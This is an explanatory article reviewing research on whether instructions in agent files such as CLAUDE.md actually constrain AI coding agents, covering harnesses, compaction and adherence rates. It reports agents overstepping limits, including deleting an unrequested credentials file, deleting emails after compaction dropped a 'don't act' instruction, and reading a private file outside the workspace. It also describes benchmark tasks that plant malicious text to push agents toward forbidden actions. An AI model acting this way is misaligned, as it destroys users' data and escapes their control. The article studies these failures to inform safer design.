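# What Users Believe Their Instructions to AI Agents Guarantee, and What the Instructions Do

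## What is an instruction to an AI agent, and what would it mean for it to guarantee something?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line, files, email or payments. An instruction is ordinary-language text that tells an agent what to do or avoid, and it works only through the model reading it. A developer might type "fix the failing tests" for a single job, or keep a file of conventions and prohibitions that the agent receives at the start of every session.

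Suppose a developer lets an agent work in a company's code repository, which is the project folder and its history. The agent can run any command the developer could, including commands that change the live database of customer records. So the developer adds a line to the project's instruction file: "Never delete production data without asking me." ("Production" means the systems that real customers depend on, as opposed to copies for testing.) The sentence is worded as a rule, and the developer may well rely on it as one. How much it protects the data depends on how the sentence is handled before a command reaches the database.

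### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The rest of an agent is the harness, the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and applies any enforced limits. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding harnesses and describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Harnesses range from about 100 lines of code in Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system in the sample whose only tool is the command line, to around a million lines in the largest commercial products.

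*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles one long input from built-in instructions, a list of available tools, the contents of instruction files, some facts about the machine and finally the user's message. From this input the model generates more text, which is either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request to run a command or use some other tool. The harness executes any tool call, appends the result to the input and sends the enlarged input back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

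Because the harness resends the conversation at every step, an instruction can influence a step only if its text is still in what the harness sends. Every model has a context window, which is the amount of text it can take into account at one time. When a long session nears this limit, the harness replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary, a process called context compaction. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost this way.

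When a model outputs a deletion command, nothing is deleted until the harness runs it. This matters a good deal for safety, because software can examine the command before it runs and refuse it. A limit that holds whatever the model outputs has to be enforced at that point or later, in the operating system or the database itself.

### Where instructions enter

Instructions reach an agent through the chat message, the system prompt and the instruction file. A chat message usually concerns the task at hand. The system prompt contains instructions from a developer or deployer, comes before the user's messages and is meant to take priority over them. An instruction file is a stored text, such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or a Cursor rules file, that the harness adds to the model's input. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this mechanism in five AI code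 editors, including Cursor, as a persistent form of prompt engineering in which the editor retrieves the relevant text from the file and inserts it into the context window.

Such files are common. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 of them from 1,925 repositories. Among the files analysed for content, build commands, implementation details and architecture each appeared in more than 60%, but security appeared in only 14.5%.

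The model receives every instruction as text, wherever it comes from. Codex labels each item in the input with one of four roles, listed here from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant. According to Bolin, instruction files have the role "user", the same as a chat message. Claude Code also delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message, after the system prompt. But a role only indicates how much weight the model should give the content. Developers train models to respect the order of priority, and no software outside the model applies it.

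In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. A programmer can separate commands from data so that the database engine never executes the data, whatever it contains. A language model has no such division because it only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from the text so far. The article is about attackers who hide instructions in documents that an agent will process, but the same point also applies to the developer's own instruction, which is one more piece of text that affects the prediction.

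### Five kinds of protection

Someone who wants to limit the harm an agent can do has roughly five kinds of protection to choose from.

- Request in text: the developer writes down what the agent should avoid. This depends on the text reaching the model and on the model applying it correctly at the moment that counts.
- Review by another model: a second model examines proposed actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. This depends on the reviewer receiving the action in the first place, and on its judgement, which can fail as the first model's can.
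- Approval by a person: the harness pauses and shows an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action. This depends on the prompt appearing for the dangerous action and on the person understanding what it describes.
- Limit enforced by software: code outside the model refuses a class of actions, for instance because the agent's database account has no permission to delete. This enforced control depends on somebody having set it up correctly and on its covering every route to the action.
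- Ability to undo: a snapshot or backup allows a person to reverse the damage. This depends on a good copy surviving from before the mistake, and on the action being reversible at all (nobody can unsend an email).

Products combine these in different ways. In recent versions of Claude Code, terminal sessions start by default in "auto" mode, in which a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones. In "manual" mode, the harness prompts the user for approval before file edits and shell commands. Barbaste and colleagues describe Codex as having permission rules, a model that reviews requests for approval, and an operating-system sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach. For Mini-SWE-Agent, they list only limits on cost and on the number of steps. If a user gave all three agents the same sentence about production data, the software available to enforce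 it would differ, and Mini-SWE-Agent would have almost none.

### "Usually does" and "cannot do otherwise"

A guarantee is an assurance that a stated class of actions cannot happen, given stated assumptions. An adherence rate is the share of relevant occasions on which an agent follows an instruction. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) used an instruction file to tell an agent to begin every new or modified function with a particular comment, then measured the share of those functions that had the comment.

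An adherence rate describes a sample of runs with a certain model, certain tasks and sessions of a certain length, and it can change when any of those change. A guarantee covers everything the model could output, including outputs nobody has seen yet. If the agent's database account cannot delete records, no output from any model can delete them through that account. Whether the records are safe from the agent also depends on the agent having no other account, the database applying its permissions properly, and nobody loosening them. Such assumptions can fail. For example, Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from MCP servers, separate programs that give an agent extra abilities through a shared protocol, must supply their own safeguards.

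Suppose for simplicity that an agent follows the instruction with probability p each time it applies, independently of the other times. The chance that it follows the instruction all n times is p^n. At p = 0.99 and n = 100, that is about 0.37, which leaves a 63% chance that the agent will at least once delete something without asking first. At p = 0.999, the chance is still close to 10%. Real violations probably cluster, for example in long sessions, which would change these figures. Even if 100 test trials produce no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

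Agents sometimes violate flat prohibitions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists user reports, including one that Claude Code committed code (recorded changes in the project's history) despite a "never commit" line in CLAUDE.md.

Existing guarantees for AI agents are narrow. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas and Nowroozi (2026) reviewed research from 2022 to 2026 and found no system that offers formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plan over a whole task. Runtime monitoring, the most mature method of enforcement in their review, gives guarantees only for single steps or short sequences. A developer may be able to establish that a particular account cannot delete particular tables, but no existing method supports the much broader claim that the agent will not damage the business.

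Calibration is agreement between how likely people think an outcome is and how often it occurs. A developer who expects the production-data instruction to hold on 95 occasions out of 100 is well calibrated if it does hold on 95. Unsafe reliance means depending on an agent's behaviour more than its reliability and the possible harm justify. A well-calibrated developer may still rely on the agent unsafely, because five unannounced deletions of customer records could be ruinous.

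A folk theory is an informal, often partly wrong explanation that people use to predict and steer a system they cannot inspect. For example, a developer might believe that the harness checks every command against the instruction file before running it. This is false, but it leads the developer to expect the agent to ask before deleting anything, and the agent may do so most of the time.

### From the file to the deletion command

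Nothing checks an instruction when a developer saves it in an instruction file, unlike program code, which a compiler can reject. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) studies 481 public CLAUDE.md files and calls the file a "write-only channel". A developer who writes "ask before deleting production data", to use the paper's example, gets no sign of whether any control will enforce it.

When a session starts, the harness looks for instruction files and adds their contents to the model's input, but some text is left out. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that by default Codex stops adding files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB, and that it ignores an AGENTS.md if the same folder has a file named AGENTS.override.md. Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md from a subfolder only when the agent reads files there. If the sentence is in the main file and reaches the model intact,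 Claude still treats it as "context, not enforced configuration", with "no guarantee of strict compliance", according to Anthropic's documentation.

The developer then asks the agent to clear out old records that are slowing down the tests. The agent searches the code, finds a database address in a settings file and runs a few queries. Each result lengthens the input, until the sentence about production data is one line among thousands. Even if compaction removes the sentence, Claude Code restores it by rereading the main CLAUDE.md from disk. It would not have been reloaded this way if the developer had written it in an early chat message instead.

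Suppose also that the address belongs to the live database, though nothing in its name shows this. For the instruction to work, the model has to apply it to the command it is about to generate. That means treating this database as production and not treating the request to clear out old records as permission to delete these ones. If the model does both, its next output is a question to the developer and the loop stops; otherwise, its next output is a tool call containing a deletion command.

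The harness receives the call and could block it at this stage. Anthropic describes a series of checks in Claude Code, including hooks (scripts that a developer attaches to fixed points in the loop) and standing rules (advance decisions to allow a call, ask first or never allow it). Claude Code does not derive any standing rule from the sentence in CLAUDE.md. Instructions in that file shape what the model attempts, but "they don't change what Claude Code allows", according to Anthropic's permissions documentation. *Formal Skill* (2026) makes the same point about SKILL.md files, which also store instructions: the software can store the text but cannot directly execute the procedure in it.

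With no matching hook or standing rule, the outcome depends on the permission mode. Manual mode requires approval for shell commands in general, so the developer sees a prompt whether or not the sentence is in the file. In auto mode, the classifier may block the command or let it through. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the command runs.

A separate control could have stopped it, but turning "Never delete production data without asking me" into one takes some work. Yan contrasts two sorts of instruction. "Never run npm publish" (the command that releases a software package to the public) translates exactly into a permission rule that blocks that command, whereas "never put customer secrets in logs" requires a judgement about what counts as a secret. The deletion instruction falls between the two. Software can recognise many deletion commands from their text, but the text may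 not show whether the target is production, so a rule that asks about every deletion would also interrupt harmless work on test databases.

If no control stops the command, the harness runs it, the database deletes the records, and the harness adds the confirmation to the model's input like any other result. Claude Code takes snapshots of files before the agent edits them, but Anthropic notes that the snapshots cannot reverse actions on remote systems such as databases. The developer can recover the records only if the company kept a backup.

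## How reliably do agents follow instructions, and why do they fail?

If no control outside the model stops a deletion command, the safety of the production data depends on how reliably the model follows one sentence in the instruction file. Researchers have measured this reliability in several ways, and compliance rates vary widely with the instruction, task and agent.

Instructions change what agents do. None of the 1,669 functions that agents wrote without an instruction file contained the comment that McMillan asked for. When a 250-line CLAUDE.md included the request, Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model added the comment to 67.7% of functions. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents on real programming problems. The agents used uv, a Python package manager, an average of 1.6 times per task when the instruction file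 mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not.

In McMillan's experiment, which covered 1,650 Claude Code sessions and 16,050 functions, the agent followed an instruction to add a simple one-line comment in 67.7% of the functions and left it out of almost a third. The rate varied widely by task. It was 84.4% for building a button and 45.1% for reworking an existing sidebar. With a comparable instruction file, the rate was 56.7% in a larger codebase, and 54.9% with Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. A developer who measures adherence in one project therefore learns rather little about the rate in another.

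Layout, the subject of much of the advice on writing instruction files, made no detectable difference in McMillan's experiment. McMillan varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, moved the instruction from the top to the bottom in five steps, and spread the surrounding text over several files. The statistics favoured length having no effect, but the experiment could have missed effects of position or number of files smaller than about six percentage points.

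Cai and colleagues studied 160 additions or changes to rules for AI code editors in real projects, using a language model to judge whether up to five commits before and up to five after each one complied with the rule. Average compliance rose from 49.14% to 72.13%. Many of the rules were new, so the first figure often describes code written before the rule existed, which suggests that much of the compliance would have happened anyway. Compliance rose from 33% to 98% for rules about software dependencies, but only from 34% to 40% for rules about project documentation. Because commits can include a person's own edits, none of these figures measures the agent's compliance alone.

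### Vague scope

Users seldom specify everything an agent must leave alone, so the agent has to infer the limits of its task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents scenarios that require this inference. In one, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files, and an old settings file with the only copy of the production credentials. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files.

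Researchers tested three models in Claude Code on 76 scenarios, each with two versions of the prompt that were identical except that one included a block stating the scope of the user's consent. Removing the block raised the rate of overreach from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6.

Because nothing else in the prompts differed, this is good evidence that a missing statement of scope causes overreach. The size of the effect is much less certain. Qu and colleagues picked the 76 scenarios by hand, and when they varied five of the scenarios' features at random, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. When they repeated the MiniMax test without the block, using a different random seed, the result was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. A human reviewer checked 50 of the automatic judge's verdicts and rejected about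 a quarter of those that found overreach. All the rejected verdicts came from one type of scenario.

Stating the scope clearly did not eliminate the problem either. Sonnet 4.6 still overreached in 3 of the 76 scenarios, and GLM-4.6 overreached in none, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 4.8%. These rates are far lower than the rates at which models omitted the comment in McMillan's experiment. Models may well follow an explicit limit on what they can touch more reliably than a coding convention, but the two experiments differ in too many ways for a firm comparison.

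The harness mattered at least as much as the model. Qu and colleagues ran four harnesses on a larger set of 500 scenarios, with no permission checks in force, and recorded the share of runs with overreach:

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

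The researchers attribute the low figures for OpenHands, an open-source harness, to the fact that it asks before continuing. Harnesses also differ in their built-in prompts and tools, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of asking. But it does show that the same model can be many times more likely to overreach in one harness than in another. An adherence rate for "Sonnet 4.6" is therefore incomplete without the name of the harness.

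Newer models still exceed their instructions. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks in ten areas such as office work, travel and finance. They started with 44 documented cases of agents doing this and made variants of them. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and one or more specific actions the user did not authorise. The researchers ran four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

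Agents overreached in 19.2% of the runs. Across combinations of model, reasoning effort and harness, the rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Overall, the rate was about the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%).

The 19.2% rate that Zhang and colleagues report does not estimate how often agents overreach in daily use, because they built the scenarios to tempt agents, and ordinary work contains fewer such temptations. Every task is based on a known failure and puts some pressure on the agent to take the forbidden action, which the sandbox leaves possible. In 118 of the tasks, the pressure is malicious text planted by a third party. The rate therefore does not support their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond the authorisation. Other features of the test lower the measured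 rate. The judge looks only for the actions on the list, so other kinds of overreach go uncounted, and no run lasts longer than about five minutes.

The tasks also never name the forbidden action or warn against it. AuthorizationBench therefore tests whether agents respect limits that a reasonable person would infer, and doesn't measure how often they would break an explicit "never". Vague scope is one of 14 kinds of pressure in the tasks, and the paper gives no separate rate for it.

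*SNARE* (2026), another benchmark of harmless requests, found overreach in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, again in scenarios designed to elicit it. The near match with 19.2% means little because both numbers depend on how tempting the designers made the tasks.

An agent that is unsure of its limits can ask the user. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, agents overreached in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before completing the task, and in 21.6% of the other runs. This is a correlation, so asking may not explain the difference. The simulated user was also more dependable than most real ones, since it always replied and always refused anything out of scope. Many questions came too late to help. In 214 of the 313 overreaching runs where the agent asked the user something, it first asked after it had already taken a forbidden action.

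### Conflicting instructions

An instruction can also fail because another one contradicts it, but the contradiction made no difference in the one such conflict McMillan tested. The main instruction file required the comment as the first line inside every function, and a second file prohibited comments of that kind inside functions. The agent added the comment to 64.1% of functions with the second file's rule in place and to 63.7% without it. The data were about 19 times more probable if the conflict had no effect than if it had one.

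This result is reassuring only if the first rule is considered alone. Every function with the comment broke the second rule, so the agent violated one instruction in 64.1% of functions and the other in 35.9%. The agent cannot follow two contradictory rules at once, and the developer gets no message about which one it broke.

The production-data example involves a different conflict, between an earlier instruction to ask first and a later request that might count as permission. Zhang and colleagues include conflicts between a user's standing settings and current instruction among the pressures they study, but again don't report a separate rate for them. Individual cases therefore make it plausible that such conflicts cause destructive actions, but nobody has yet measured how often.

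### Priority that training instils and nothing enforces

Developers try to settle conflicts between instructions in advance by training models to follow an order of priority. Text that the agent finds in a web page or file ranks below the system prompt and the user's messages. During training, the model sees examples in which these sources disagree, and the developer rewards outputs that follow the higher-ranking one. This makes the model more likely to follow the order of priority but doesn't guarantee that it will.

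McMillan cites the paper that proposed such a hierarchy and a later one that found this kind of hierarchy unreliable. According to the later paper, models responded more to social cues, such as claims of authority or expertise, than to formal markers of rank.

Even when the ranking works, it offers little help to a developer who relies on CLAUDE.md, because the file has the same rank as the chat. If the user asks the agent in chat to clear out old records, the ranking does not place the older, more general instruction in the file above that request.

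The malicious tasks in AuthorizationBench test how agents treat text from third parties, the lowest-ranked source. In each task, a third party's document or message either tells the agent to take a forbidden action or contains a forged policy or approval. A model that ranked its sources perfectly would ignore these commands and forgeries. Across 87 pairs of tasks, where the tasks in each pair differed only in the type of pressure, agents overreached in 17.6% of runs with malicious text and 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressure. The rates with malicious text ranged from 11.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 24.9% for GLM 5.3.

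Every version of these tasks put pressure on the agents, so the experiment cannot show how much of the overreach would have happened without the planted text. There is even less evidence on the conflict that matters most to developers, between an instruction file and a later request in the chat.

### Loss in context compaction

When a harness compacts a session, an instruction survives only if the summary includes it or the harness adds it back. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested the consequences with an experiment modelled on a reported incident. They gave an agent access to an inbox and asked it to suggest emails to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". Once the session passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message to carry on, with no approval to delete anything.

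Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them.

The summaries kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. Of the 75 sessions that lost it, 28 ended in unapproved deletions (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). When the researchers restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. One likely reason some deletions continued is that a summary can change the task as well as drop the limit. In the session that the paper reproduces, the summary turned a request to suggest deletions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails.

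The same researchers planted 15 different instructions in long histories of chat, tool use and online research, and found that on average only 17% survived compaction. Many more survived in short histories, roughly 90% at 10,000 tokens in one of the settings. The test was partly artificial, because each chat history consisted of about 128 separate conversations joined end to end, and a summariser could reasonably drop a remark from the first one. Most of the models were also fairly small. But no method kept more than 28.6% of another 126 instructions, which came from real GitHub issues and were present while the agents worked on those issues.

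*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. One of its benchmarks asks an agent to rebuild an existing program under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two.

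Meanwhile the agents kept working competently. For the two largest-context models with enough data, task scores barely changed when the researchers triggered compaction earlier and therefore more often. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading the files it has written, but a rule from the opening message isn't stored anywhere else. A developer who judged the session by its output would see no sign that the agent had lost the rules.

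Salle and colleagues found that, in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The likely reason, according to Wang and colleagues, is that harnesses ask for summaries that help the task continue, covering its goals, current state and next steps. A limit on the agent's behaviour, such as "Ask me before deleting anything", is none of these, so an otherwise good summary may leave it out.

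Compaction is the best-documented cause of failure over long sessions, because researchers can check whether the summary still contains the instruction. Losing an instruction doesn't always lead the agent to violate it. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted nothing in 47 of the 75 sessions where this happened. Some agent developers acknowledge the general problem. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that Codex shows users a warning after compaction that long threads and repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

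The loss is also partly avoidable. Wang and colleagues built a component that extracts such instructions and attaches them to the summary as a separate list, which raised retention above 90%. The model must still apply the instructions it receives. With this component, it chose the compliant option 93.4% to 96.3% of the time in multiple-choice tests of what it would do next.

### Decline over long sessions

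Agents can become less likely to follow an instruction even while it remains in the input. In the largest effect McMillan measured, the odds that the agent would add the comment fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function it wrote in a session. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not.) At that rate, an agent that started with an 80% chance of adding the comment would have about a 69% chance after ten more functions. The sessions were mostly short, with a median of 14 turns, so compaction probably contributed little to the decline.

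The average hides different patterns across tasks. When agents added a login system, adherence dipped and then recovered, with no overall trend. When they built an analytics page, the odds of adherence fell by about 17% with each function. For one type of file in that task, adherence was 98% over the first three functions and 14% from the sixteenth onwards, but for other types it stayed high throughout. Adherence therefore depends on the kind of code the agent is writing as well as how much it has written, which simple forgetting would not explain.

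Agents still followed the instruction part of the time after first breaking it. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and the agent commented 55% of the functions after it. A developer who glanced at the first few functions, or at a random later one, could easily conclude that the agent was following the rule.

McMillan noticed the decline during the analysis and had not planned to test for it, which makes replication more important than usual. The decline recurred in a second codebase and with Opus 4.6. Its cause is unknown. The model may give less weight to one line as the input grows, or uncommented functions earlier in the session may act as examples for later ones. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

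Cai and colleagues found a slower decline across commits. Compliance was 76.03% in the commit that introduced or changed a rule and fell to about 65% by the fourth and fifth commits after it. They suggest that rules go out of date and that growing contexts dilute them, but they tested neither explanation. Compliance may also be higher at first because a developer who has just written a rule is probably working on the code it concerns and paying attention to it.

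Both studies deal with coding conventions. Each of McMillan's sessions began with a single request and had no further user messages, unlike a working day in which a developer keeps redirecting the agent. It is reasonable to worry that a prohibition on deleting data would weaken in the same way, but this is still an extrapolation.

### Pressure to finish the task

Developers train agents to complete tasks, but a limit sometimes prevents them from finishing. This training may lead agents to break such limits, though the evidence is mostly indirect.

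In several of the AuthorizationBench tasks, an agent's drive to finish could lead it to overreach. In some, the permitted route takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. In others, somebody without authority describes the forbidden action as urgent or reasonable. Agents overreached more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious text (17.6%), so they can overreach without an attacker. We can't tell from these rates how much of the overreach comes from a drive to finish, because ordinary pressures also include ambiguous wording and misleading notes from earlier sessions.

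Agents overreached about as often in runs where they completed the task (19.1%) as in runs where they failed (19.7%). Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, the overreach rate did not correlate with the completion rate. One might expect overreach and success to go together if agents overreached mainly to get the job done. Every task also had a permitted route to completion, so overreach was never necessary.

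However, an agent may fail to find that route and keep trying. In one task, a user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was somewhere in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash listed the running processes, looked through the home directory outside its workspace and read a private finance file before it ran out of steps. This does look like pressure to finish, though one run cannot show how common the pattern is.

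There is firmer evidence that following instructions takes extra work. Gloaguen and colleagues compared agents with and without instruction files on 300 established programming problems and 138 new ones from less popular projects. Files written by a language model slightly lowered the success rate, and files written by the projects' own developers raised it by 2.4% on average, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance. With instruction files, the agents ran more tests and searched and opened more files. They cost over 20% more to run with the model-written files, and GPT-5.2 produced about 20% more reasoning text with the developers' files.

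The agents generally followed the instructions, so disobedience does not explain why the files failed to help. In their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder, and they advise developers to state only minimal ones. If so, each extra rule takes some of the agent's effort away from the task. The experiment did not examine whether agents respond by quietly dropping the rules that matter most. It measured success by whether the code passed its tests, and code can pass every test even if the agent ignored a prohibition.

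### How small failure rates add up

An agent that follows an instruction 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of following it on all of 100 independent occasions. To raise that chance to 95%, the agent could fail no more than about once in 1,950 occasions. Testers would need nearly 6,000 trials without a violation to show a failure rate that low at the usual 95% confidence level. No experiment described here ran close to that many trials for any one prohibition.

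The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but their causes suggest they are not. If a summary drops an instruction, the agent may violate it at any later step in the session. A model that misreads the scope of a task will probably misread it again on the next attempt.

Suppose half of an agent's sessions are short, with 99.9% adherence, and half are long, with 98.1%. The average is still 99%, but the chance of no breach in 100 occasions is 90% in the short sessions and 15% in the long ones. That averages to 53%, well above the 37% from applying the 99% average to every session. In general, if adherence p varies between sessions, the chance of no breach in n occasions is the average of p^n, which is never lower than (average p)^n.

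In an extreme case, an agent follows the instruction perfectly in 99 sessions out of 100 and breaches it on all 100 occasions in the other. The expected number of breaches is the same in all these cases, one per 100 occasions, but correlation concentrates them in fewer sessions.

This is partly good for the production database, since a second deletion in the same session may add little to the damage of the first. But it also makes a clean record less informative. With the extreme agent, a developer has about a 61% chance of seeing 50 perfect sessions in a row, and could take them as proof that the instruction works.

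Zhang and colleagues' data show such clustering. They ran 30 of their tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations, which gave 720 pairs of agent and task. In 24.3% of the pairs, the agent overreached at least once. If each run had carried an independent 19.2% risk, the figure would have been about 47%. The paper does not give the single-run rate for these 30 tasks, but if it was near 19.2%, the agents that overreached on a task did so in about 2.4 of the three runs on average. Repeating a test that an agent has passed is therefore less informative than testing it in a new situation.

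Even if failures cluster in certain sessions, few sessions are likely to be free of them when the adherence rate is low and the agent has many occasions to follow the instruction. In McMillan's three longer tasks, the agent wrote an average of 15 to 17.5 functions per session, with adherence between 45.1% and 72.7%. The published counts imply that the agent added the comment to every function in at most 16 of 690 such sessions.

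## What do developers believe their instructions do?

The trouble an 85% adherence rate causes depends partly on what the developer expected. A developer who expects three failures in 100 will probably check less of the agent's work than one who expects fifteen. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which workers over-delegate to an AI system more when they overestimate its chance of success.

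The direct way to study this is to ask developers how likely an agent is to follow a particular instruction, run the agent, and compare their answers with what it does. A search found no such studies. The available evidence comes from surveys, interviews, public complaints, the instruction files themselves and one experiment on a related question, so most statements about what developers believe are inferences.

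### Measuring calibration

To test a developer's beliefs about the instruction "Run the tests before every commit," a researcher first has to fix the conditions, because adherence varies with the model, the harness, the task and the length of the session. The researcher might then ask, "How many of the next 100 commits this agent makes in this project will it run the tests before?" The developer might answer 97, while the agent runs the tests before only 85.

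The calibration gap is the average stated probability minus the observed adherence rate, here 97% − 85% = 12 percentage points. The agent failed 15% of the time, five times as often as the 3% the developer expected.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the agent followed the instruction and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the agent follows the instruction on 85 of 100 occasions, a developer who always states 97% gets 0.03² = 0.0009 on each success and 0.97² = 0.9409 on each failure, for an average of 0.142. Always stating 85% would give 0.128.

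The two scores are close because most of the error comes from not knowing which occasions will be the failures. If the adherence rate is p and the developer always states f, the score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term, 0.1275 in this example, does not depend on what the developer says. Only the second term, the square of the calibration gap, reflects overconfidence, and here it is 0.0144.

A developer can also have no calibration gap and still know very little about which instructions agents follow. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) linked 621 versions of instruction files to 6,541 commits that agents made in 268 repositories. They had a language model write scripts to check whether each commit complied with particular instructions. Agents complied more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those that agents followed consistently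 and those that they essentially never followed.

In an extreme version of this split, an agent always follows 85 of a file's 100 instructions and never follows the other 15. A developer who gives every instruction an 85% chance of being followed has a calibration gap of zero and the same Brier score as before, 0.128, but can't tell which instructions to rely on. A developer who knew which ones the agent follows would score 0. A useful study would therefore ask about each instruction individually and report the results for each one.

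The Brier score is also a poor measure of how well developers predict rare disasters. If an agent respects a prohibition 99% of the time and the developer predicts 99.9%, the overconfidence adds only 0.00008 to the score, even though violations are ten times as common as the developer expected. For a rule about deleting production data, comparing the expected and actual numbers of violations is more informative.

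Sample size limits the precision of all these measures. An observed rate of 85 out of 100 is consistent with a true rate between about 76% and 91%, at 95% confidence. With 17 out of 20, the range is about 62% to 97%, so the developer who said 97% might have been nearly right.

Two developers can make the same forecast for different reasons. One might say 97% after watching the agent for months, and another because they think the harness checks every command against the file but occasionally has a bug. Their forecasts would probably differ for a longer session or an unfamiliar task. The researcher could tell them apart by asking what would happen if the agent tried to commit without running the tests. The correct answer is that the commit would go through unless a separate control stopped it.

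### An experiment on prompt writers

The closest study to this design concerns chatbots and personality traits, rather than agents and prohibitions. For *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) recruited 80 people online and asked them to write a system prompt for a companion chatbot that gives emotional support. Before chatting with it, they rated how strongly their prompt would bring out each of eight pairs of opposite traits, such as honest and sycophantic (too eager to agree or flatter).

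The researchers compared these predictions with scores derived from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For each pair of opposite traits, they collected activations while the model answered under prompts that called for one trait and under prompts that called for the other. They averaged each set and took the difference between the two averages as the direction for the trait. A participant's prompt scored highly if it pushed the activations far in that direction.

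The researchers excluded one of the 16 traits, "toxic", because no prompt activated it. Participants misjudged 11 of the other 15 by a statistically significant amount. They overestimated how honest, factual, empathetic and encouraging their chatbots would be, and underestimated how sycophantic they would be. Karny and colleagues describe this as an optimism bias. But participants made their largest error on seriousness, a neutral trait. They expected their chatbots to be much less serious than the scores indicated.

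For all 15 traits, participants who predicted more of a trait tended to have prompts that scored higher on it. The correlation for empathy was 0.68. Participants apparently had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more of a trait, but were worse at predicting how much they would produce.

Even the second part of that conclusion needs caution, because the scores measured the prompt's effect on activations rather than the chatbot's actual replies. Karny and colleagues also scaled the scores against prompts written to bring out each trait as strongly as possible. A participant who gave a chatbot 9 out of 10 for honesty may have meant only "very honest", not close to that extreme. The researchers acknowledge that their rating scale may have exaggerated the errors. The measure was particularly weak for factual traits. In a check on test prompts, the intended level of the trait explained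 only about a third of the variation in the score.

The chatbot ran on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model by current standards, and larger models may follow system prompts more predictably. The participants were also members of the public, not necessarily developers. The experiment gives some reason to expect that people who write instructions are optimistic about them, but it doesn't show how optimistic a developer would be about a rule in CLAUDE.md.

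One of its side results may carry over better. After ten minutes of chatting, participants were asked whether they had arrived at the character they wanted, and their average rating was about 6 out of 7. Either they did not notice the errors in their predictions or the errors did not matter to them. In both cases, a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that the instructions worked as the user expected.

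### Confidence and doubt among practitioners

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, followed by a survey of 115 others. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood the agent's behaviour, 24.3% said they partly understood it, and 0.9% said they did not understand it at all. But almost half of the interviewees said they understood it only partly or not at all.

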